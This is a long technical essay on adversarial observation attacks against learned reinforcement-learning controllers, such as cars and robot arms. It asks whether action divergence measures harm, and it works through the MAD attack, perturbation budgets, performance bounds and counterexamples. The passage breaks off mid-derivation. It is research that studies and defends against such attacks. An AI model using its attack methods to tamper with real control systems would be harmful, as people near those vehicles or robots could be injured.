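# Action divergence as a measure of harm when learned control policies are attacked

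## What does it mean to measure an attack by how much it changes a policy's actions?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps each observation to a probability distribution over actions. Engineers have trained such policies for games, simulated robots, vehicles and power grids. In all these uses, a small, well-chosen change to the observation can lead to a very different action, and researchers who study such attacks need a way to measure how harmful an attack is.

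One popular method looks only at the policy's actions. It records the probability the policy gives each action under the true observation and under the tampered one, then computes the distance between the two distributions, called the action divergence. This is easy to compute because it requires no simulation of what happens next and no judgement about which actions are good. But because it includes no information about consequences, it may not track them.

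### A car, its rewards and its costs

The usual mathematical model for a car that keeps its lane and stops at junctions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (the car's position, heading and speed, the distance to the stop line, the other traffic), a set of actions a (steering angle, brake, throttle), and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function r scores each step, perhaps for progress along the route and staying near the middle of the lane.

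The policy, written π(a | s), is usually stochastic: it gives probabilities, and the controller draws its action from them. At the junction these might be 95% "brake" and 5% "coast". For steering, a common choice is a normal distribution, with a neural network supplying the mean. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and training aims to make its expected value large:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

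The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Two more quantities help measure how good a single decision is. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) writes Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and V(s) for the expected return from s when the policy also chooses the first action. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). With a well-designed reward function, braking before a red light has a higher advantage than coasting. A learned estimate of V or Q is called a critic.

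If safety is expressed only through the reward, a large enough bonus for speed can outweigh the penalty for a collision. The constrained Markov decision process therefore adds a separate cost signal, such as 1 for every step on which the car is over a stop line or too close to the vehicle ahead. The goal is then to maximise expected return while keeping the expected cost over an episode at or below a threshold κ. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed κ in some episodes.

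An attack can move return and cost in different directions, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) score them separately in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call an attack effective if it raises the expected cost, and stealthy if it does not lower the expected return. They prioritize cost because they consider a vehicle hitting something a more serious failure than one arriving late.

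Neither return nor cost is the same as harm, which here means a worse outcome for people, property or the system than would have occurred without the attack. Suppose tampered readings make the car roll through a stop line at an empty junction. Its return rises because it arrives sooner, and its cost rises because it crossed the line, but no harm results. Now suppose the tampering makes the car brake hard on an open road, and the driver behind runs into it. Its return falls, but its cost stays at zero because it broke no rule that the cost signal covers.

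### What an observation attack changes

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attack on a learned controller: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Action divergence comes up mostly with attacks on observations. The standard model of these attacks is the state-adversarial Markov decision process from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). An adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), and the policy draws its action a from π(· | ν(s)). The next state s′ still depends on the true state, through P(s′ | s, a). If a car is 3 metres from the stop line but its sensor reads 8, the policy picks an action suited to 8 metres and the car carries it out from 3. The model also covers worst-case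 sensor error with no human attacker, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with a car that drives into a wall because its satellite position is slightly off.

Without some limit the adversary could show the policy anything at all. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, which says how far any single component of the observation may move:

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

Budgets vary between experiments. Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range on Atari games. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose attack targets agents that act from camera images, allowed 24/255.

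*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false observation affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the policy's action. By contrast, an attack on the dynamics, such as changing the speed of the surrounding traffic, changes the next state whatever the controlled car does. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about observation attacks more formally. Once the policy π and the adversary ν are fixed, they merge into a single policy, π∘ν, in an otherwise unchanged environment. It is therefore natural to measure an observation attack by how much the actions of π∘ν differ from those of π.

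Memory complicates this a little. The agents that Wang and colleagues attacked use each image to update an internal state that carries over to later steps, so an altered image can leave the current action unchanged and still change later ones. For such an agent, "the action it would have taken on the clean observation" is ambiguous unless we also specify whether its memory is clean.

### Measuring the gap between two action distributions

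Write P for the action distribution on the true observation and Q for the one on the false observation. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1, and for a finite list of actions it equals ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|. KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

KL divergence has no upper limit, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. It becomes very large when Q gives a tiny probability to an action that is common under P. Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded and symmetric because it compares each distribution with their even mixture and averages the two KL values (some texts add them instead). Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q, so it requires a way to measure the distance between actions. The simplest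 measure is the distance between the two mean actions, or between the two actions the controller would actually pick.

These measures can disagree even in ordinary cases. The table shows three cases for the car, calculated with natural logarithms. At the junction, the attack cuts the probability of "brake" from 0.95 to 0.60, and the remaining probability goes to "coast". In the two steering cases, the attack shifts the steering angle by 2°. One steering policy has a standard deviation of 1° and the other has no randomness.

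| Measure | Junction | Steering, with 1° of randomness | Steering, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.68 | 1 |
| KL, true to false | 0.33 | 2.0 | infinite |
| KL, false to true | 0.56 | 2.0 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.69 (its maximum) |
| Wasserstein | 0.35 × the distance from "brake" to "coast" | 2° | 2° |
| Plain action distance | 0 ("brake" is still likeliest) | 2° | 2° |

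The 2.0 in the middle column comes from a formula that much of this literature relies on. When both distributions are normal and share a covariance matrix Σ that does not depend on the state, KL reduces to

KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where μ(s) is the mean action on the true observation and μ(ŝ) the mean on the false one. With a single action this is half the squared shift, measured in standard deviations. So the score depends on the policy's own randomness as much as on the steering. Halve the standard deviation to 0.5° and the same 2° shift scores 8 instead of 2. A KL of 8 for one policy and 2 for another may describe identical movements of the wheel.

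The problem becomes severe when the policies are deterministic. Any two different fixed actions have infinite KL, as *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) notes, and a TV of exactly 1, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives as a reason for finding TV too crude. In the last column of the table, a shift of 0.01° would therefore produce the same TV and KL as a shift of 2°. Jensen-Shannon divergence has a milder form of this problem even for normal distributions. In an example from *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), it levels off as two normal distributions stop overlapping, while Wasserstein distance keeps growing with the gap between them.

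Zhang and colleagues call TV "malformed" for deterministic policies, so they add normal noise with standard deviation σ to each action before comparing them. For small shifts, TV is then proportional to d/σ, where d is the distance between the two actions. Their constant of proportionality is √(2/π), which is halved on the 0-to-1 scale used here. This works, but the analyst chooses σ, and the size of the score depends on that choice. A controller that always takes the top-scoring action from a short list has no such parameter. TV is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so a change from "brake" to "brake gently" counts as much as a change from "brake" to "accelerate".

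### Three jobs for one number

Action divergence first of all gives attackers something to maximise. Earlier attacks had mostly used a critic to find the observation that leads to the worst action, and they failed when the critic was poor. Zhang and colleagues wanted an attack that needed no critic, and proposed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack:

ν(s) = the ŝ in B(s) that maximises KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ) )

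For a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance, maximizing the KL divergence means moving the mean action as far as the budget allows, measured relative to the policy's own randomness. The search has to start from a small random perturbation, because at ŝ = s the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Liu and colleagues write the same attack with the two distributions in the opposite order. This makes no difference when the covariance is fixed, because KL is then symmetric, but it can change the result in other cases. The formula does not include reward, cost or the next state.

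Schott and colleagues put MAD in a family of attacks with short-term divergence objectives, separate from attacks that plan over many steps to lower the return or cause a chosen event, such as a crash. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces KL with the Bhattacharyya distance, −log ∫ √(P(a) Q(a)) da, which measures how little two distributions overlap. On a simulated car that had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, attacks using this distance cut reward more than attacks using KL, Jensen-Shannon or Wasserstein. The paper measures success by average episode reward, although its tasks come from a suite built around safety constraints. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes a policy-divergence attack among five objectives and evaluates all of them in closed loop, where the agent's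 actions affect the states it meets next.

Defenders try to minimize the same quantity. During training, they find the allowed perturbation that changes the action distribution most at each visited state, and add the resulting divergence to the training loss as a penalty with weight λ. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), two groups proposed this independently. One wanted policies that vary smoothly from state to state. The other, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, had a theorem that bounds the loss of return in terms of the largest TV an attacker can cause. They used KL instead because it is more convenient and TV is never more than √(KL/2). The penalty depends only on how much the action distribution changes, so a policy that ignored its sensors would incur no penalty, however badly it drove the car.

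The last use of action divergence is to describe an attack's effect. Wang and colleagues report "Action-KL" in a column next to the drop in reward and discuss it as "behavioural deviation", though they also note that KL alone is insufficient. Here the divergence is a reported result and plays no part in optimisation, and readers will tend to assume that a larger value means a more harmful attack.

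### What "a sound proxy for harm" could mean

Each of these uses places different requirements on the measure. Any test of it must also specify how to combine values across states, because divergence is defined at a single state and harm over a whole drive. One can take the largest value over all states or the average over the states visited, in either clean or attacked runs. If a drive lasts a thousand steps and the attack changes the action distribution at just one of them, by a KL divergence of 2, the maximum is 2 and the average is 0.002. Divergence also compares two responses to the same state, while harm compares two drives, and after a few attacked steps the car may be somewhere the unattacked car would never have gone.

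Calling divergence a sound proxy could mean that any attack whose divergence stays below a threshold fixed in advance causes no more than a stated amount of harm. A single attack that stays below the threshold and causes a crash would refute this. At a threshold of zero the claim is trivially true, at least for a policy without memory, because identical action distributions in every state produce the same driving. The claim's usefulness depends on how far above zero the threshold can be set and whether real attacks ever fall below it. The training penalty relies on divergence being a sound proxy in this sense.

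It could also mean that every attack whose divergence exceeds some threshold makes the outcome worse. A single harmless attack with high divergence is enough to refute this. The MAD attack relies only on the weaker claim that the perturbations that maximise divergence do damage reasonably often.

If divergence is reported as a score, it needs a third property, which is that ranking attacks by divergence also ranks them by harm. A rank correlation can measure how closely the two rankings agree. If they agreed exactly, there would be a threshold of either kind for the attacks compared, but both thresholds could exist even if divergence ranked the attacks between them poorly. Ranking several attacks on one policy is an easier test than ranking attacks across policies, because KL depends on each policy's own randomness. A table that compares a defended policy with an undefended one relies on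 the ranking holding across policies.

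## What does a small divergence guarantee?

Several theorems show that if the divergence stays below one threshold, the loss stays below another. They cover lost reward, cost and any harmful event, and nearly all of them rest on one short identity. They are often of little practical use, because they give a meaningful bound only when the divergence is smaller than a serious attack would cause.

### From single actions to a whole drive

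The identity is the performance difference lemma, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It compares any two policies in the same environment. Since a fixed policy and a fixed adversary merge into a single policy π∘ν, one of the two can be the clean policy π and the other the attacked one. Write π′ for π∘ν. Then

J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[ A(s, a) ],  with s ~ d′ and a ~ π′(· | s)

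Here A is the advantage function of the clean policy, and d′ is the distribution of states the attacked car visits, with later visits weighted less. So the lost return is the sum, along the attacked drive, of how much worse each action is than what the clean policy would do on average in that state. If the attack makes the car coast at three junctions, coasting lowers expected return by 2 units each time, and the car otherwise drives as before, the total loss is 6 units, ignoring discounting.

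The proof starts from V(sₜ), the return the clean policy could expect from step t onward. After the attacked car acts, the reward it receives plus the discounted return the clean policy could expect from the next state is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). Subtracting V(sₜ) from this gives, on average, the advantage of the action. If we multiply each difference by γᵗ and add up the results over the drive, every V(sₜ₊₁) cancels against the same term in the next step, which leaves the attacked car's return minus V(s₀). The teaching note *Performance Difference Lemma* reaches the same result by expanding one step at a time, and sets the undiscounted version for fixed-length episodes as an exercise.

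Divergence enters because a policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. In any state, therefore,

E[ A(s, a) ] under π′ = Σ [ π′(a | s) − π(a | s) ] A(s, a)

The size of this sum is at most the total variation (TV) multiplied by the gap between the best and worst advantage in that state. TV measures how much probability the attack moved, and the gap measures how much it matters which actions the probability moved to. A bound that uses only divergence keeps the amount moved but replaces the gap with its largest possible value.

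### The bound on lost return and its constant

Zhang and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind as their Theorem 5. Let V′ be the value of a state under the strongest adversary the budget allows, and Rmax the largest absolute reward for a single step. Then

max over s of [ V(s) − V′(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of TV( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] Rmax

with ŝ ranging over the allowed perturbations of s. The proof borrows a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which limits the difference in return between any two policies in terms of their average TV.

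In September 2026 Andam and colleagues reported that the constant is wrong. The step of the proof that deals with immediate rewards omits a factor of 1/(1−γ). With the factor restored, the two parts of the constant combine neatly, because 1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)² = 1/(1−γ)². Their version also averages the TV over d, the states that the clean policy visits, instead of taking the maximum:

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ ( 2 Rmax/(1−γ)² ) · E[ TV(s) ],  with s ~ d

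At γ = 0.99 the old constant is 19,802 times Rmax and the new one is 20,000 times Rmax, a difference of 1%. With heavier discounting the percentage difference grows, and the original inequality can fail. For example, suppose a car earns 1 at every step on a road beside a ditch. One wrong action puts it in the ditch, where it gets −1 at that and every later step. The clean policy never takes the wrong action, and the attacked policy takes it with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the clean return is 2 and the attacked return is 1.27, a loss of 0.73. The old constant gives a bound of 0.6 on this loss, which is too low, while the corrected constant gives 0.8.

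The error had little effect on later work. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, still used the old constant. They replaced the TV with the budget ε multiplied by an upper limit on how sharply the policy network can respond to its input, computed from the sizes of the weights in each layer. Pruning sets weights to zero, which cannot raise that limit and so cannot loosen the bound, whatever the constant. They concede that the bound "can be loose in practice".

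The corrected bound also follows from the lemma if we swap the two policies. The average is then over clean states, and the values are those of the attacked policy. These values lie between −Rmax/(1−γ) and Rmax/(1−γ), so the values of the best and worst actions in a state differ by at most 2Rmax/(1−γ). The bound's other factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the lemma.

Averaging over clean states is convenient for an evaluator, who only needs to record an ordinary drive, feed the tampered observations to a second copy of the policy that does not control the car, and compare the two action distributions at each step. The attacked car may end up in states that never occur in the recording. The bound uses a worst-case assumption for those states, which is one reason its constant is so large.

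A guarantee that covers every attack within the budget requires an upper bound on the divergence that any allowed perturbation can cause. Zhang and colleagues point out that a gradient search gives only a lower bound on the maximum divergence, possibly far below it. They get an upper bound with convex relaxation, which finds an easily computed region containing every output the network could produce within the budget. The MAD attack relies on a search, so a low score under it doesn't rule out a worse perturbation.

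### How small the divergence has to be

If rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax, the return lies between −Rmax/(1−γ) and Rmax/(1−γ). No attack can cost more than the distance between those limits, 2Rmax/(1−γ), and nobody needs a theorem to know it. The corrected bound improves on this trivial limit only if

average TV < 1 − γ

At γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, the average TV has to stay below 0.01. To guarantee that the attack lowers the return by no more than a tenth of its possible range, the average TV has to stay below 0.001.

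For a controller that always takes the top-scoring action from a short list, this means that the guarantee holds only if the attack changes the chosen action in fewer than one step in a hundred. If the TV of 0.35 at the junction in the earlier example is typical of the drive, it is 35 times the limit. When the controller outputs one exact steering angle, any change to that angle gives a TV of 1. Adding random noise to the angle can lower the TV, but the guarantee then applies only if the car actually drives with that noise.

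Most papers report KL divergence instead of TV. The limit already mentioned, TV ≤ √( KL/2 ), is Pinsker's inequality. It also holds for averages: the average TV is at most the square root of half the average KL. Because TV is the same in both directions, an evaluator can use whichever direction of KL is smaller. The inequality guarantees an average TV below 0.01 only if the average KL is below 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. For a steering policy with a standard deviation of 1°, that means a shift of less than 0.02°. A shift of 2° gives a KL of 2, which guarantees only that TV is at most 1.

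The ditch example shows that the TV bound is close to the actual loss in some environments, so a crude proof doesn't explain these numbers. At γ = 0.99, an attacked policy that takes the wrong action with probability 0.01 per step loses 100.5 units of return out of a possible 200. As that probability shrinks, the ratio of the loss to the TV approaches 2Rmax/(1−γ)². No smaller constant could hold for every environment, because in some of them the effect of a single wrong action is permanent.

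### What the advantage term adds

Most roads are more forgiving than that, and Andam and colleagues have a second bound that can reflect it. With Amax for the largest absolute advantage anywhere,

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ −(1/(1−γ)) · E[ A(s, a) ] + ( 2γ Amax/(1−γ)² ) · E[ TV(s) ]

Both averages are over the states the clean car would visit. The first term measures how bad the attacked policy's actions are in those states, and the second accounts for the attacked car drifting into other states.

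Only the first term depends on which actions gained probability. Suppose the attack on the junction moves 0.35 of probability from "brake" to "coast". The expected advantage at that state falls by 3.5 if coasting is worse than braking by 10 units of return, but by only 0.035 if coasting is worse by 0.1. If coasting is slightly better, the expected advantage rises. The TV and the KL are the same in all three cases.

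For weak attacks, the advantage term accounts for nearly all of the loss, although the constant in front of the TV term makes this hard to see. The corresponding bound in *Constrained Policy Optimization* replaces Amax with the largest expected advantage of the attacked policy in any single state, which is smaller and shrinks as the attack gets weaker. If γ = 0.99, the TV is 0.001 in every state, and no advantage exceeds 1 in absolute value, the TV term is 19.8 in the version with Amax and at most 0.04 in the sharper version, while the advantage term is at most 0.2.

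Let D be the largest gap between the best and worst action in any one state, measured in the clean policy's expected return. A smaller D means a more forgiving environment. By the lemma, the loss is at most D/(1−γ) times the average TV over the states the attacked car visits. If the car can always recover from a mistake while losing no more than 2Rmax, the bound beats the trivial limit for every average TV below 1. Beside the ditch, D is 2Rmax/(1−γ), which is a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99, so the bound beats the trivial limit only when the average TV is below 0.01. The guarantee can therefore differ a hundredfold between two roads even when the policy network, the attack and the divergence are the same. D can't be computed from the action distributions alone. Estimating it takes a critic, which the MAD attack was designed to do without.

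All of these bounds limit the change from the clean return, which may itself be poor. Zhang and colleagues give a toy environment with three states and two actions, in which the attacker can make any state look like any other. The best ordinary policy earns a return of 100 from every state without an attack and 0 under attack. A policy that chooses either action with equal probability in every state earns 50 with or without the attack, because its action distribution never changes.

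### Bounds on cost

The argument carries over to safety costs almost word for word. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and Cm, the swapped form of the lemma gives

J꜀(π′) ≤ J꜀(π) + ( Cm/(1−γ)² ) · E[ TV(s) ],  with s ~ d

where J꜀ is the expected discounted cost. The safe reinforcement learning literature has several relatives of this inequality. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses one that combines a cost advantage with the square root of the average KL. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) derives another by way of the data-processing inequality: the distributions of the next state can differ by no more than the action distributions do, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Both papers compare a policy before and after a training update, but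 the underlying inequalities apply to clean and attacked policies too.

Liu and colleagues connect cost to the attacker's budget. They assume that the policy is smooth, in the sense that moving the observation by a distance x changes the action distribution by a TV of at most Lx. With a budget of ε, TV can then never exceed Lε. They also define pₛ as the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state in one step from s. Their Theorem 2 covers an attack on a single step, after which the policy sees correctly again:

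increase in expected cost ≤ 2Lε ( pₛ Cm + γCm/(1−γ) )

The first part in the brackets is the immediate danger, and the second is everything that might follow. Liu and colleagues conclude from the pₛ term that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but the pₛ term barely changes the bound. With Cm = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bracket is 99 if the next step cannot be unsafe and 100 if it certainly can be. The difference is small because the bound already assumes that every later step might incur the maximum cost. In reality, distance from danger matters mostly through its effect on those later steps.

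Theorem 3 covers an attack on the whole episode. For a policy that keeps its expected cost within the limit κ when nobody attacks it,

J꜀(π′) ≤ κ + 2LεCm ( 1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)² ) ( max pₛ + γ/(1−γ) )

Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the right-hand side falls to κ when ε or L goes to zero. This is a weak sense of "tight", because it doesn't establish how loose the bound is at the budgets an attacker would use. At γ = 0.99 the total cost cannot exceed 100Cm in any case, and even when κ is zero, the bound is below 100Cm only if Lε is under about 0.0025. The simpler inequality at the start of this discussion of costs gives a bound below 100Cm for any TV below 0.01. Theorem 3 adds a link between divergence and two things an engineer can influence, the smoothness of the policy and the size of the sensor error.

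Limiting the increase in cost also does not guarantee that the cost stays under κ. Liu and colleagues prove that, given a suitably rich set of policies to choose from, the best permitted policy uses its whole cost allowance when breaking the safety limit would bring more reward. Any increase in cost then takes that policy over the limit.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) bounds average reward and average cost per step without discounting, which avoids the powers of 1/(1−γ) that cause much of the trouble so far. Its bounds depend instead on a constant that measures how sensitive the long-run mix of states is to a change in the policy. For this purpose, an older bound used Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run mix. But the 2025 result assumes ergodicity, which roughly means that the system keeps returning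 to all its states. That assumption fails for crashes, where a guarantee matters most, because a crashed car does not return to the road.

### A bound for any harmful event

Reward and cost are imperfect measures of harm, but KL divergence gives a guarantee that uses neither. The guarantee applies to any event determined by the course of a drive, such as a collision within the first 1,000 steps. Let p be the event's probability without the attack and q its probability with it.

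The probability of one particular course of events is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting state, the probability of each action given the state, and the probability of each next state given the action. An observation attack changes only the action probabilities. In the ratio of attacked to clean probability everything else cancels, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. Hence

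K = KL( attacked drive ‖ clean drive ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | ν(sₜ)) ‖ π(· | sₜ) ) ]

with the average taken over attacked drives. The KL divergences of the separate steps simply add up. Reducing a whole drive to the answer "collision" or "no collision" discards information, and discarding information cannot increase KL. So

q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ) ≤ K

The left-hand side is the binary KL divergence between probabilities q and p. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound, q ≤ p + √(K/2).

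Suppose that the total K is 0.01 and the collision probability without an attack is 0.001. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.072 on the collision probability under attack. The binary KL gives a bound of 0.0082, which is still about eight times the original probability. The bounds differ so much because Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit on the absolute rise whatever the starting probability, while under the binary KL a given rise requires more divergence when the event is rare.

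The table gives the same calculation for other totals, again from a clean probability of 0.001. The last column shows the constant shift in steering angle that would produce each total over 1,000 steps, for a policy with a standard deviation of 1°.

| Total KL over the drive | Highest q by Pinsker | Highest q by binary KL | Equivalent steering shift per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.0027 | 0.0014° |
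| 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.0082 | 0.0045° |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.037 | 0.014° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.045° |

Once the total KL reaches ln(1/p), which is 6.9 here, the bound allows a collision probability of 1. A steady shift of 0.12° is enough to reach that total. No proof could give a tighter bound from K alone, because some attacks reach the bound. Suppose a drive has one decisive junction, where accelerating always causes a collision and nothing else does. If the attack raises the probability of accelerating from 0.001 to 0.0082 and changes nothing else, the total KL is 0.01 and the collision probability equals the maximum in the table.

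The formula needs the KL from attacked to clean, averaged over attacked drives. An evaluator with only clean recordings can add up the KL from clean to attacked instead, but the same total of 0.01 in that direction allows a collision probability of up to 0.0135. If the clean probability of harm is exactly zero and K is finite, the attacked probability is also zero, because the attacked policy can do only things that the clean policy might also have done. This rarely helps in practice, since a policy with normally distributed steering gives every angle some chance.

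For policies with memory, the derivation requires the clean action distribution at each step of the attacked drive to come from a second copy of the policy, which has received the true observations since the start and so has a clean memory. If both copies had the same corrupted memory, the comparison would miss any harm the attack does through memory.

Working with whole drives also helps with lost return. Suppose a drive ends after each step with probability 1−γ. The discounted return then equals the expected reward on the final step, multiplied by 1/(1−γ), and a drive lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the total KL up to the final step, gives

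| J(π) − J(π′) | ≤ ( 2Rmax/(1−γ) ) · √( average KL / (2(1−γ)) )

This bound is tighter than the trivial limit whenever the average KL per step is below 2(1−γ), or 0.02 at γ = 0.99. That threshold is a hundred times the 0.0002 obtained by converting each step to TV first. Converting first gives a looser bound because TV bounds grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the square root of the total KL grows only with the square root of that number. The allowed steering shift rises from 0.02° to 0.2° per step, still far below a shift of 2° at every step.

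### Which way the implication runs

Each of these inequalities gives an upper bound on harm in terms of divergence, so a large harm requires a minimum amount of divergence. For instance, an observation attack needs a total KL of at least 2.8 to raise a collision probability from 0.001 to 0.5. If an evaluator sees collisions rise that much while the recorded total stays near zero, the divergence was recorded incorrectly, perhaps because of the choice of states or the treatment of memory.

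These upper limits on the loss do not imply that a large divergence causes harm. They still hold when the loss is zero or when the attack happens to improve the driving. They also do not rank attacks by harm, since an attack with a limit of 5 units may reduce the return by 4, while one with a limit of 50 may not reduce it at all. Of these results, only the performance difference lemma is exact, and it includes the advantage of each action as well as its probability. If an attack moves all the probability from one action to an equally good one in every state, TV is 1 and the lost return is zero.

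## How can actions change greatly while the task is still done well?

Take a car on an empty road with two lanes in its direction. Both lanes lead to the same place at the same speed, and the reward function treats them alike. The policy chooses the left lane with probability 0.99, only because it happened to settle on that habit in training. An attack reverses the two probabilities. The KL divergence is

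0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.98 × ln 99 ≈ 4.5

and the car arrives on time in the other lane.

Further on, the car reaches a junction with crossing traffic, where the policy brakes with probability 0.99 and drives on with probability 0.01. An attack lowers the probability of braking to 0.89. The KL divergence is only 0.08, but the probability of driving into traffic has risen from 0.01 to 0.11.

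| | Open road | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 0.99 left, 0.01 right | 0.99 brake, 0.01 drive on |
| Attacked probabilities | 0.01 left, 0.99 right | 0.89 brake, 0.11 drive on |
| KL, clean to attacked | 4.50 | 0.081 |
| KL, attacked to clean | 4.50 | 0.169 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.64 | 0.026 |
| Total variation | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss of return | 0 | 0.10 × the gap between braking and driving on |

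All four measures are larger for the harmless lane change than for the dangerous change at the junction, by a factor of about 10 for total variation (TV) and 55 for KL from clean to attacked. Reversing the probabilities at the junction would also give a KL of 4.5, and the car would then drive into traffic 99 times in 100. The same KL can therefore mean no loss or an almost certain crash. The advantage term in Andam and colleagues' second bound separates these cases, because the two lanes have the same advantage.

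The example assumes that the attack changes the lane preference only once. If the attack reversed the preference every second, the car would weave back and forth, and the lanes would no longer be equally good choices.

### Interchangeable actions

Some actions are equally good because they do the same thing. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) uses a grid of four rooms in which the agent has several copies of the action "Right". If an attack moves all the probability from one copy to another, the total variation distance (TV) is 1, but the agent's path does not change.

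To remove this kind of redundancy, we can add up the probabilities of all actions that lead to the same next state before computing the divergence. Merging actions can never increase the KL, but it requires knowing which actions to merge. Baram and colleagues, who were trying to improve exploration rather than study attacks, learn this by training a model to guess which action took the agent from one state to the next. In an environment without randomness, two actions are copies if the model gives both nonzero probability for the same transition.

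Merging copies doesn't help with the two lanes, because they lead to different states that happen to have the same value. Duan and colleagues point out that this is common in navigation, where several routes often reach the goal. They cite this as a reason to attack the whole action distribution, since an attack aimed at one sampled action may leave the policy with good alternatives. But moving the whole distribution from one good route to another can also easily produce a large divergence and a small loss.

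*Drowning in Routine* (2026), a paper on training agents for tasks with many turns, calls a state "routine" if every action the policy might take there leads to the same probability distribution over returns. If an attack changes the policy in only one routine state, and only shifts probability among those actions, it cannot change that distribution, however large the KL divergence. Few real states will meet this definition exactly, but many may come close.

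### Movements that the task does not constrain

When actions are continuous, the harmless changes often lie in particular directions in the action space. A gripper's pose has six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, so a robot arm with seven joints has one degree of freedom left over. The elbow can swing in a circle around the line from shoulder to wrist while the gripper stays still. Suppose such a swing changes six of the joint angles by about 0.1 radian each, and the policy controls each angle with a standard deviation of 0.01 radian. The KL divergence is then about 300, even though the gripper hasn't moved.

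Robot engineers deliberately use this freedom. The control software in *CRISP* (2025) projects secondary commands, such as returning the joints to a resting position, onto movements that do not disturb the main task. An evaluator could use the same projection to remove the harmless part of an action shift and measure only what remains.

Whether that part is harmless depends on the surroundings. Mazzaglia, Backshall and colleagues (2024), in *Redundancy-aware Action Spaces for Robot Learning*, tested a real arm on five tasks where the elbow's position matters, such as reaching into a confined space. A policy that specified only the gripper's pose and left the elbow free never succeeded on four of the tasks and succeeded 40% of the time on the fifth. A policy that also controlled one joint directly succeeded 80% to 100% of the time.

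A robot can also perform its task well until it exceeds a limit. In *Extreme Motion Generation via Hybrid Null-Space Control for Straight-Line Path Following* (2026), a conventional controller keeps the tool on its line, and a learned policy commands only the movements that do not affect the tracking. The policy's actions can change a lot without moving the tool off the line, but they determine how close each joint comes to its limit, and any violation ends the episode.

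Human movement is similar. *A computational theory for the production of limb movements* (2021) quotes Todorov and Jordan's "minimum intervention principle", which holds that people correct a deviation only when it interferes with the task. A deviation can start to interfere partway through a movement. In an example from *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026), a sideways error becomes harmful only close to the target.

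A little algebra shows when KL would treat directions correctly. Let Δ be the shift in the mean action, and let H measure how sharply the expected return Q falls as the action moves away from the best one. For small shifts from the best action, the loss and the divergence are

loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ H Δ  and  KL = ½ Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

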